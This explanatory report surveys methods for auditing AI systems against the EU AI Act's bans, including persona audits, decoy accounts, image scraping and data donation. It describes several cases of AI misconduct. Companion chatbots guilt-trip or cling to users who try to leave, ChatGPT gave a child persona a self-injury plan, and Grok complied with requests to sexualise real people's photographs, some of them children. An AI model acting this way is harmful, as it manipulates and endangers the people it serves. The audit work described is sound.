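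These results are good evidence that significant harm is reasonably likely, which is one condition of Article 5(1)(b), because a child could follow a plan for self-injury. They are weak evidence of exploitation because the group had no adult accounts for comparison. ChatGPT may have given everyone the same answers, which would be a failure to protect children but not necessarily an exploitation of their age. The conversations also began with the persona asking for harmful information, so they don't show that ChatGPT would have led a child towards the subject. The test was of ChatGPT as it was in mid-2025, and OpenAI has since replaced its models.

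### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they benefit when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested whether six popular apps try to stop users from leaving. They used the language model GPT-4o to play the user:

1. GPT-4o started a casual conversation in a new account or a fresh chat, and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion.
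2. It then sent a goodbye chosen at random from a list, such as "I think I'll log off now".
3. The researchers recorded the companion's reply and ended the test.
4. They repeated this 200 times for each app, and two of them classified the 1,200 replies.

Companions replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming the companion would suffer, hinting at a secret or a selfie, and pretending to hold the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on mental health and produced no manipulative replies. By the rule of three, its true rate in such conversations could still be as high as 1.5%.

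The two coders agreed almost perfectly, but they were also the study's authors, and independent coders might have judged some replies differently. A court might regard "You're leaving already?" as ordinary politeness. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Character.ai advertises that its users create the characters, so another user, rather than the company, may have created a clingy personality there.

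The audit is more relevant to the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) than to the ban on exploitation, because GPT-4o played an ordinary user and gave no sign of youth, disability or hardship. Repeating the study with matched child and adult personas would directly test whether these apps put more pressure on vulnerable users.

### What experiments with people add

A fake account can record manipulative messages but can't show whether they affect people. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,178 American adults to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, and analysed the 1,161 who passed a comprehension check. Each participant then sent a goodbye chosen from a short list and received, at random, either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or continue for up to ten minutes.

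| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 | 0.93 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell them | 98 | 3.60 |

All five manipulative replies had a statistically significant effect on both measures. Apart from chance, the groups differed only in the reply they received, so this is strong evidence that the replies caused people to stay.

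The experiment also suggests that many people stayed against their own wishes. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply, and in about 75% of them the participant said again that they wanted to leave. The extra messages were associated with self-rated anger and curiosity, but not enjoyment. This association is weaker evidence, because participants reported their feelings afterwards and the researchers did not assign those feelings at random.

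The experiment has two large gaps as evidence for Article 5(1)(b). Its participants were adults with an average age of 42, so it does not show how a lonely 12-year-old would react. It also does not show significant harm, because the most effective reply kept people an average of only 82 seconds longer than the neutral farewell. The effect might be much greater for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for months, or much smaller once that person has heard the same plea 50 times.

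Researchers could fill the first gap by measuring whether manipulation affects vulnerable people more than others. An ethics board is unlikely to let them manipulate distressed children, but it might approve the opposite experiment, in which half of a group of teenage users switch to an app that politely lets them leave. If those teenagers then slept more, spent less or reported less distress than the others, the study would provide evidence on both distortion and harm. However, the two apps would probably differ in other ways that could also explain the results.

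### Decoy accounts in New Mexico v. Meta

The most prominent court case to use fake child accounts is New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, filed in December 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn't Guaranteed in New Mexico AG's Trial*, the attorney general's office created decoy accounts posing as children aged 14 and younger. Meta's platforms showed these accounts sexually explicit images and posts even when the supposed children had expressed no interest in such content. The state also alleged that Meta failed to detect and disable an account for a fictional mother who offered her 13-year-old daughter for trafficking.

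The state alleges that some decoys attracted thousands of friends and followers, most of them men, the Albuquerque Journal reported. In May 2024, police arrested three men who had allegedly solicited the decoys for sex, according to ABC 17 News. They arrested two of the men at a motel where the men allegedly expected to meet a 12-year-old girl. An ordinary sock-puppet audit can only suggest that a child would be in danger, but here real adults responded to the decoys.

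To protect children from other users, the New Mexico Department of Justice had to distinguish Meta's conduct from the men's. Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the department targeted the design of Meta's products. A complaint under Article 5(1)(b) would face a similar problem, because the ban concerns what an AI system does. Meta's AI produces the recommendation that a stranger follow a child's account, but not the stranger's message.

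At the trial, Meta's lawyer argued that investigators had used stolen accounts and real people's pictures and were "not trying to replicate a true teen experience" (The Verge Today, *Meta new mexico los angeles kids safety jury trial*, 2026). The state's lawyer denied this, and said that one picture was an investigator's own face made to look younger and that another was AI-generated. Meta's side also alleged that the photograph on a decoy account called Issa Bee showed a real woman, whom a suspected predator could have found through a Google search. Whether or not this was true, a tester can avoid the risk by using an invented face and running an image search on it first.

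Meta lost both stages of the case. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that in March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, totaling $375 million. To count the violations, the jury had to decide how many under-18s in the state used the platforms because they hadn't been properly informed of the risks, or wouldn't have used them if they had been. Decoy accounts can't show that number, because it depends on what real teenagers would have done if properly informed.

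In August, after a second trial without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, mostly to treat young people. His findings about harm drew on surveys, clinicians, teachers and statistical experts. One expert estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. An internal Meta document from 2019 reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The decoys could show that such contact happened to particular accounts, but the evidence of how often Meta's system encouraged it came from Meta's own figures.

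The judgment also bars under-18s in New Mexico from romantic or sexualised conversations with Meta's chatbots, and limits them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. The judge wrote that harmful use of the chatbots was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". But the judge refused to order changes to Meta's recommendation algorithms, partly because such an order would probably violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

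The state's announcement, *New Mexico Wins Historic Court Judgment Against Meta*, puts the total at $942 million and says the reforms will last five years. Education Week (2026) noted that the reforms apply only to children in New Mexico and that their effectiveness is uncertain. Meta said it would appeal, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

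Much of the evidence in the case would also be relevant to Article 5(1)(b), although the case did not apply a similar test. The decoy accounts showed what the platforms delivered to users who appeared to be children. Evidence about real people was needed to show that the platforms changed teenagers' behaviour and harmed them. Fake accounts may now help with enforcement too, because the judge declined to appoint a child safety monitor and left the state to report any breach. An investigator could open an account posing as a teenager in New Mexico and check whether a chatbot still flirts with the user.

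### Whether puppets behave like people

Meta's complaint about the "true teen experience" is a common objection to sock-puppet audits. TikTok made a similar one in 2022, saying that the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test did not reflect how real people use the app. A script may like every video about dieting, whereas a real teenager would also watch football, send jokes to friends and get bored. Since a recommendation system reacts to behaviour, the script can receive recommendations that a real teenager would not.

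This objection is much stronger against claims about how often an app does something than against claims that it can do it. If an app sends a sexual message to an account that says it is 12, the auditor has shown that the app can do so, and real children can send the same words as the script. In the companion-app audit, every conversation ended with a goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in only about 12% of real conversations on Flourish and in an earlier study, and in 23% of those on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If 12% of conversations include a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes receive a manipulative reply, only about 4% of conversations contain such a reply. But the share with a goodbye rose above 50% in long conversations, so the most devoted users probably meet these tactics far more often.

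Unrealistic fake accounts can also miss harm. A four-message conversation can't show how an app treats somebody who has confided in it for a year, and an account that never spends money won't receive the offers reserved for paying customers.

One way to answer the objection is to copy real people's behaviour, as Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues did in a 2024 study of political videos on YouTube. Their bots first watched the same videos, in the same order, as real users whose browsing histories the researchers had. One bot then kept following the real user's history, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan material than the real users had chosen.

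This result is a reason not to blame a platform for everything a user sees. A teenager's feed may be full of dieting videos because the system pushed them, because she searched for them, or because her searches and the recommendations reinforced each other. A replay study can separate these explanations better than an invented persona can. The same design could start with the histories of teenagers who have had eating disorders and test whether recommendations then lead towards more harmful videos or away from them.

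Replaying histories also has drawbacks. Researchers need real users' records, and those of vulnerable teenagers are especially sensitive. The platform's algorithm and available videos may have changed since the original user watched. Conversations are harder to replay than lists of videos because a chatbot will give new answers, and the user's old messages will soon stop making sense as replies.

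### Personas driven by language models

A language model can react to those new answers. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes fake accounts controlled by a language model. The researchers prompt the model to imagine it is a person of a given age, sex, race, education and political type, living in or near a particular American city. They choose cities at random in proportion to population and use nine political types defined by the Pew Research Center. This lets them create many varied personas without writing a script for each one. The age brackets start at 18, so testing how a platform treats children would require new personas.

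The main risk is that a model told to imitate a vulnerable user, such as a poor 70-year-old woman, will act out a stereotype, and the platform will then react to the stereotype. Researchers can check for this by comparing the fake accounts' clicks or messages with those of real people from the same group. They should also save everything the model writes, because it may drop the role or write so calmly and sensibly that it no longer resembles someone in distress.

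A test for exploitation may not separate the effect of a persona's stated age from the effects of other changes in its messages. Suppose a researcher changes the age from 35 to 12 and lets a language model write all the messages. The persona's vocabulary and interests will change too, and perhaps its willingness to answer personal questions. If the companion app then applies more pressure, the cause could be the stated age or any of these other changes. The result doesn't show that the app responded to age itself, but it still describes how the app treats a user who talks like a child, which is close to what a real child would experience.

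A fixed script isolates the effect of the stated age but becomes unnatural after a few messages, so the researcher can begin with short scripted conversations in which only the age differs, then let the model continue from the same starting points for an hour or a week. If the system puts more pressure on the child persona than on the adult from the first reply, the stated age is probably the cause. If the difference appears only in the longer conversations, the researcher can take the child persona's messages, change the stated age to 35, and replay them on a new account to see whether the pressure continues.

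## Collecting and sampling what a system publishes

A fake account can show that a system will send harmful material to a certain kind of user, but not how much of it the system produces overall. If a system publishes its outputs, researchers can count them. In a scraping study, they collect public outputs in bulk, usually with a program, and analyse a sample:

1. Define the population. The researchers decide which outputs they want to describe, over which dates, and what counts as one output.
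2. Collect without a content filter. Searching for the word "bikini" would find many sexualised images, but not what share of all images they make up.
3. Sample at random, so that every output has the same chance of selection.
4. Label each sampled output according to a written definition. An AI model usually does this first, and people then check some or all of its labels.
5. Estimate the total by multiplying the share of outputs with the label by the size of the population.
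6. State the error, which includes mistakes in labelling as well as the luck of the sample.

### Three counts of Grok's images

In the winter of 2025–26, three groups used this method on Grok, the chatbot whose images led to the two new bans in Article 5. Grok's maker, xAI, also owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. A user can reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok posts the result publicly.

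X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. A New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after it.

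AI Forensics, a European research group, published the first count on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, at least a quarter of them requests for an image, and 20,000 images that Grok had generated. Google's Gemini model labelled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those as showing women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar shares. Bouchaud described the collection as not exhaustive and did not estimate a total.

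The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images generated by Grok. An OpenAI model labelled 12,995 of them as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the group's estimate of 3,002,712 such images in total. The group's broad definition, quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, covered realistic images of people in underwear, swimwear or "similarly revealing clothing", as well as sexual positions and fluids.

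Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images using one AI model to identify images of women and another to classify whether an image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

| | Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues, for The New York Times |
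|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images analysed | 25 December to 1 January | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 525,000 |
| What they counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
| Share of images | 53% | 65% | 41% |
| Estimated total | None | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |
| Share showing women, from each study's figures | About 43% | Up to 43% | 41% |

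The two totals differ by 1.2 million, mainly because the Center's includes men and children and the Times estimate does not. The Independent reported that almost two million of the Center's three million images showed women, which is close to the Times estimate. The Center's period was also two days longer, but those days came before the surge and added only about 200,000 images.

The three studies have nearly the same results for women (last row of the table), so a large error in any one of them is unlikely. However, their definitions and dates differ, and all three relied on AI models that may make similar mistakes.

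Sample size hardly matters here. With 20,000 random images, the Center's 65% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points. With 525,000, the margin for the Times' 41% would be about 0.1 points. Deciding whether an ordinary swimsuit counts as sexualised affects the results far more.

Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports a fourth figure, which looks much lower. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, while the Center's total works out at 190 a minute. Copyleaks counted only the images it judged nonconsensual in the stream it observed, so its figure doesn't cover everything Grok posted.

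### How a small labelling error changes a rare count

The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or 0.505%. Applied to all 4.6 million images, that share gives 23,338. The standard error of a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images is:

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*] = √[0.00505 × 0.99495 / 20,000] ≈ 0.0005

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 0.41% to 0.60%, so the total could plausibly be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

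That range allows for the luck of the sample but assumes that every label is right. The standard correction for wrong labels uses two properties of the classifier. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other images that it correctly leaves alone:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the Center had simply trusted a model that flagged 101 images and had a sensitivity of 95%. The corrected total would depend almost entirely on the false-positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity:

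| False-positive rate | Images wrongly flagged in the sample | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24,600 |
| 0.1% | About 20 | 19,700 |
| 0.2% | About 40 | 14,900 |
| 0.5% | About 100 | 200 |

If the model wrongly flagged one image in 200, nearly all of its 101 cases would be mistakes. At the same error rate, only about 8,000 of the three million images counted as sexualised would be mistakes, because sexualised images are so common that there are far fewer others for the model to flag wrongly.

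The Center avoided this problem by checking every flagged image of a child by hand. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reports that reviewers confirmed that each person clearly appeared to be under 18. This should have removed most false positives, but it could not recover images of children that the model had missed. If the model caught only 80% of the images of children, the true total would be about 29,000.

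The published accuracy figure doesn't show how many cases the model missed. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95% for the model. This score combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged images that are real cases. Precision depends on how common real cases are in the test set. Suppose a test set contains 100 real cases and 100 other images, and the model misses five of the real cases and wrongly flags five of the others. Its F1 score is 95%. At the same rate of wrong flags, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms in a sample of 20,000 images with hardly any real cases.

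Bouchaud's study also shows why hand-checking matters. Gemini classified 2% of the 20,000 images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Those could include 18-year-old adults and children in ordinary clothes. Bouchaud examined them and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the sample, less than a third of the Center's share. Chance alone doesn't explain the gap, but the Center used a broader definition, and most of its images came from the days after Bouchaud's collection ended.

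Later accounts have sometimes overstated the certainty of the Center's finding. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote that Grok had produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center's figure is the middle of a range, not a minimum, and it counts sexualised images, some of which might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

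### A fuller check of requests and results

A later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), had more evidence for each case. It sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had declined the researchers' request for research access, so they set up ten accounts that visited the page of Grok's replies at random times and collected about 20 recent conversations per visit. The accounts gathered just over two million conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image.

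For each of these, the team gave an AI model the conversation and the images before and after Grok's edit. They asked the model whether the user had explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and whether Grok had complied. The model answered yes to both questions in 2,643 of the 50,041 conversations it could process. One researcher then read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526.

Without that check, the team would have reported a rate of 5.3% instead of 3.05%. The model's false-positive rate was only about 2.3%, but it still wrongly flagged 1,117 conversations.

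Missed cases are harder to rule out. Fontana and colleagues thought there were probably few, because the model had missed hardly any in a validation sample of 200 conversations. But only 100 of those came from the more than 47,000 conversations that the model had not flagged. If one in 100 unflagged conversations contained a real case, the model would have missed about 470, and the true rate would be about 4%.

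The model also couldn't retrieve the images in 1,436 conversations, possibly because users or X had deleted them, and these images may have been worse than average. If none of these conversations contained a sexualised image of a real person, the overall rate would be 3.0%. If all of them did, it would be 5.8%. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by saving each image as soon as they find it, though saving sexualised images of children may itself be a crime.

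### What the images cannot show about consent

The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not assess consent, although the new ban on intimate imagery depends on it. The Independent notes that the group did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell which images were edits of real photographs or whether the originals were already sexualised. The group's three million images may include pictures of people Grok invented and of swimwear models who asked Grok to alter their own photographs.

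The surrounding conversation provides some evidence. Bouchaud found that 95.3% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. In some examples, teenage girls posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Men then replied with sexual requests about the same pictures, and Grok complied.

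Fontana and colleagues looked at how users referred to the person in the picture. In 57 of the 1,526 confirmed cases, users presented themselves as that person, and in the other 1,469 they referred to somebody else. Most of those 1,469 images were therefore probably nonconsensual, but the team cautioned that the wording is only a proxy for consent. A user may post a friend's picture with permission, or pretend to be the person in it.

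The strongest public evidence that an image is nonconsensual comes from the person in it. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who replied "I didn't give you my permission" to a sexualised picture of herself. Researchers could search the replies to a random sample of images for such objections. The count would be a minimum for nonconsensual images in the sample, since many people never see the images Grok has made of them.

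These studies also don't use the Act's definitions. In 54% of Fontana and colleagues' confirmed cases, users asked for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit, and in 42% they asked to remove clothing or show more of the body. A regulator might accept many of the second group as intimate imagery and reject many of the first. Researchers who want to support a complaint should label each image by the legal definition and save the request and the original photograph with it.

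### What X changed

X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source. In mid-January it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire before the restrictions, compared with fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. This is good evidence of a real fall because the group used the same measure before and after, but the cause is less clear. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the first restriction and nearly all of them afterwards, so the fall may reflect better safeguards, a different group of users, or both.

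The problem persisted. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Fontana and colleagues conducted their entire study after both restrictions and found confirmed cases throughout. Their rate of 3% can't be compared directly with the earlier 41% to 65%, because they counted only explicit requests about real people that Grok had fulfilled. Without earlier data of the same kind, they could not tell whether such cases had become rarer.

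The researchers found that nine users accounted for 20% of the confirmed cases of abuse. X could presumably have found these users more easily than the researchers did.

A scrape of X also misses whatever people generate in private. X's restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations from the app and website and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The conversations were not a random sample, so we can't tell from them how common such use was. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse images, found more extreme pictures on a dark web forum, where users said they had used Grok to make them. The pictures included topless images of girls (*Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'*, 2026).

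In June, sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician were still accessible on Grok's website, according to a Wired investigation described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

### What regulators did

Several governments acted within weeks. AI Forensics' timeline records that French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. On 12 January Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok. California's attorney general followed on 14 January. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Triggers UK Investigation* (2026) records that the UK's data protection regulator was also investigating in February.

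The most important European case began in late January, when the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act. This law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

The scraping studies are well suited to this kind of case because the Commission has to decide whether X properly assessed a risk, which doesn't require proof that any particular woman refused consent. An estimate of three million sexualised images in 11 days is strong evidence that the risk was large. The estimate can't show what safeguards X had considered or rejected, but the documents that the Commission ordered X to keep may.

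The Commission had still not decided the case when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026. Ofcom reported on its own investigation in October, in *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Clubic reports that SpaceX, in its filing to sell shares to the public, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million.

The new bans in Article 5 apply only from 2 December 2026, so none of the images from that winter can breach them. To support a complaint under the bans, researchers would have to repeat their counts with images made after that date. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed the bans when it had not yet enforced its existing law. One argument for them is that they apply to the provider of an AI system wherever people use it, whereas the Digital Services Act, according to AI Forensics, does not currently cover Grok's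 own website and apps.

### Countdown timers and other deceptive designs

Scraping can also detect deception, sometimes more conclusively than it detects intimate imagery, because a program can check whether a claim is true. The best-known example is *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Chicago. "Dark patterns" are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make.

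Mathur and colleagues ran a program on about 11,000 popular English-language shopping websites. The program chose a product, added it to the basket and went to the checkout, as a customer would, and saved the text on some 53,000 product pages. The researchers used software to group similar pieces of text and then read the groups. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 of the websites, or about 11%.

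Many of these were merely pushy, but 183 websites displayed false messages. For example, 140 of them had a countdown timer for an offer that continued after the timer ran out. A single screenshot could not have shown this, so the researchers had to wait for the timer to end and check whether the customer could still get the same price. They also identified 22 outside companies that supplied such features ready-made, so a regulator could stop the same trick on many websites by acting against one supplier.

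The 11% is probably an underestimate because the program analysed only text and would have missed a misleading colour or a hidden button. Consumer authorities have since found higher rates by having people inspect websites. In 2023, the European Commission and national authorities reported that 148 of 399 online shops used at least one of three manipulative practices, and that 42 had fake countdown timers. In 2024, an international network of consumer authorities found at least one dark pattern on about 76% of the 642 subscription websites and apps it examined. These figures do not show that the problem grew, because the three studies covered different kinds of site and counted different practices.

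A false timer is clear evidence of a deceptive technique, which is part of the first condition for the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). But most timers are simple scripts, and the ban covers only AI systems, so ordinary consumer law is usually the better basis for a complaint. The crawl would be more relevant to Article 5 if an AI system chose which customers saw the timer or wrote a different false claim for each of them. One visit per website would then not be enough, and the researchers would have to combine the crawl with fake accounts.

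### Published mortgage decisions

Sometimes the law requires companies to publish their decisions, so researchers don't need to scrape them. Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders must report each mortgage application, including the applicant's race, sex and income, and whether they approved the loan. The records describe people with real credit histories, which matched testers cannot imitate.

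In 2021, Emmanuel Martinez and Lauren Kirchner of the news organisation The Markup analysed more than two million mortgage applications from 2019. They used a statistical model to compare applicants who were alike in 17 respects, including income, debts and loan size. In *The Secret Bias Hidden in Mortgage-Approval Algorithms*, they reported that lenders were 80% more likely to reject Black applicants than similar White ones.

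Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores. They report these scores to the government, which removes them from the public records to protect applicants' privacy. The objection is serious, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lender rejects 5% of applicants with high scores and 30% of those with low scores, whatever their race. If 20% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants have low scores, the rejection rates are:

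White applicants: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%

Black applicants: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

Black applicants are 50% more likely to be rejected, even though the lender treats everyone with the same score alike. An outsider who can't see the scores can't distinguish this lender from one that marks applicants down for being Black.

Researchers with access to the missing information have reached different conclusions at different times. Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston obtained additional details from lenders about mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990. Lenders had rejected 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of White ones, and a gap of about 8 percentage points remained after the team adjusted for those details. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Neil Bhutta, Aurel Hizmo and Daniel Ringo later used confidential federal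 records that included credit scores. Risk factors explained most of the gap in recent applications, leaving only 1 to 2 points, part of which probably reflected other risks that the researchers could not observe.

This later result weakens The Markup's finding as evidence of direct discrimination. The lenders may still have discriminated indirectly, because a rule based on credit scores can put Black applicants at a disadvantage. The public records are good evidence of that disadvantage, but they can understate it because they don't include people whom a lender discouraged from applying.

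The records are most useful for choosing which lenders to investigate. They omit credit scores, which might explain why a bank rejects many Black applicants. That explanation is less convincing if the bank rejects a far larger share of them than its competitors in the same city do, for similar loans and incomes, unless it attracts applicants with unusually low scores. A regulator can obtain the scores to check.

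## Records supplied by real users

In data donation, real users give researchers records of what a system showed them, charged them or decided about them. These records are useful because few companies have to publish their decisions the way American mortgage lenders do, and fake accounts don't work when a decision depends on a real history. A tester can't invent five years of taxi trips to see what the next trip pays, or be suspended from a courier job without having had one. Only the drivers and couriers have such records.

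Volunteers can all do the same thing at once and compare the results, let a program record what their browser or phone sends and receives, or ask a company for their personal data and pool the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) uses the term "crowd-sourced audit" when real users collect information from a platform while using it, by hand or with a program.

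### The same groceries at the same time

Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, bought the pricing-software company Eversight in 2022. It advertised the software to shops as a way to run price experiments that customers would not notice. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes how this policy group, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union looked for those experiments:

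1. In September 2025 they ran five tests, each covering one Safeway or Target store. Volunteers joined four of the tests by video call and met in a conference room for the fifth.
2. Everyone opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same store and added the same 18 to 20 products to their basket.
3. The volunteers took screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. They also answered questions about their age, race, sex and income.
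4. The researchers discarded incomplete or mistaken submissions, such as screenshots of the wrong size of cereal box. Of 437 submissions, 193 remained.

Instacart showed 74% of the products at more than one price, and some at five. Where prices differed, the highest was on average 13% above the lowest. The same basket from a Safeway in Seattle cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, depending on the volunteer. The store, products and time can't explain the differences, because they were the same for everyone. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly every volunteer belonged to one of seven groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. A price change halfway through the session might have produced two such groups, but is unlikely to have produced seven.

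Instacart said it assigned shoppers to these tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. The researchers compared prices by age, race, sex and income and found only small differences that chance could explain, which is consistent with Instacart's account.

The Instacart study could have missed a small bias. At a Target in Ohio, the published basket totals had a standard deviation of about 2.5%. If that was typical, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points for a comparison between two equal halves of the 193 volunteers, and about 1.2 points for a comparison between 20 volunteers and the rest. A 3% surcharge for one race would probably have shown up, but a 0.5% surcharge would not. The study therefore proves that Instacart showed people different prices, but it does not support a claim of discrimination.

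The estimated cost to families is less certain. Groundwork Collaborative estimated about $1,200 a year by applying an average difference of 7% between baskets to $17,424, Instacart's figure for a family's yearly groceries. In the totals published for the five stores, the highest at each store was between 4.5% and 8.4% above the lowest, so $1,200 is roughly the gap between a family that always gets the highest prices and one that always gets the lowest. If Instacart ran short, random tests, as it said, few families would get the highest prices all year.

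The screenshots also could not show who had set a price. Instacart said that retailers control their prices, but Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added its own charge, and that it had been testing how large that charge should be.

Instacart announced the end of the programme on 22 December 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Politicians had also noticed the findings by then. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* mentions a proposed federal law against some kinds of individualised pricing.

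### Recording what a courier's phone sends

Screenshots suit a one-hour test, but a program can record weeks of ordinary use. For example, a browser extension can log every price or advertisement that a volunteer sees. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2021 that each platform needs its own tool, and that researchers had demonstrated the method only on desktop computers. This second limitation is serious for studies of couriers and drivers, who work through phone apps. Researchers can instead record the traffic between the app and the company's servers.

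*Reverse engineering per le masse* (Priori, 2024) describes such an analysis of the app that couriers in Italy use to work for Glovo, a food delivery company. A courier had lost access to the app the day after joining a strike. The company blamed a technical error. When the courier's lawyer asked for the data it held, the company replied that it had kept only contract and registration details.

The researchers couldn't analyse traffic from a banned account or recreate the same circumstances with another courier, so they never found out why the company had suspended this one. They could still find out what the app normally collected, with the help of a volunteer whose account worked:

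1. They installed the app on a clean Android device, logged in with the volunteer's account and left it running for 48 hours without touching it.
2. They examined the app's code to see what data it could collect.
3. They routed its traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded the messages.
4. They used another program to log every time the app read the device's location.
5. They did this in July 2021 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023, because Glovo released a new version about once a week.

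Glovo's courier app read the courier's location even at two in the morning, outside working hours, and sent location data to outside companies. One message to Glovo's own server also contained an unexplained "rating" of 4.5. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reported that this was an active, hidden score of couriers' performance, separate from the "excellence score" they could see. Glovo declined to comment.

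The message proves that the courier's record included a number called "rating". But the researchers had only one account, so they couldn't tell whether the number differed between couriers, how Glovo calculated it or whether anything depended on it.

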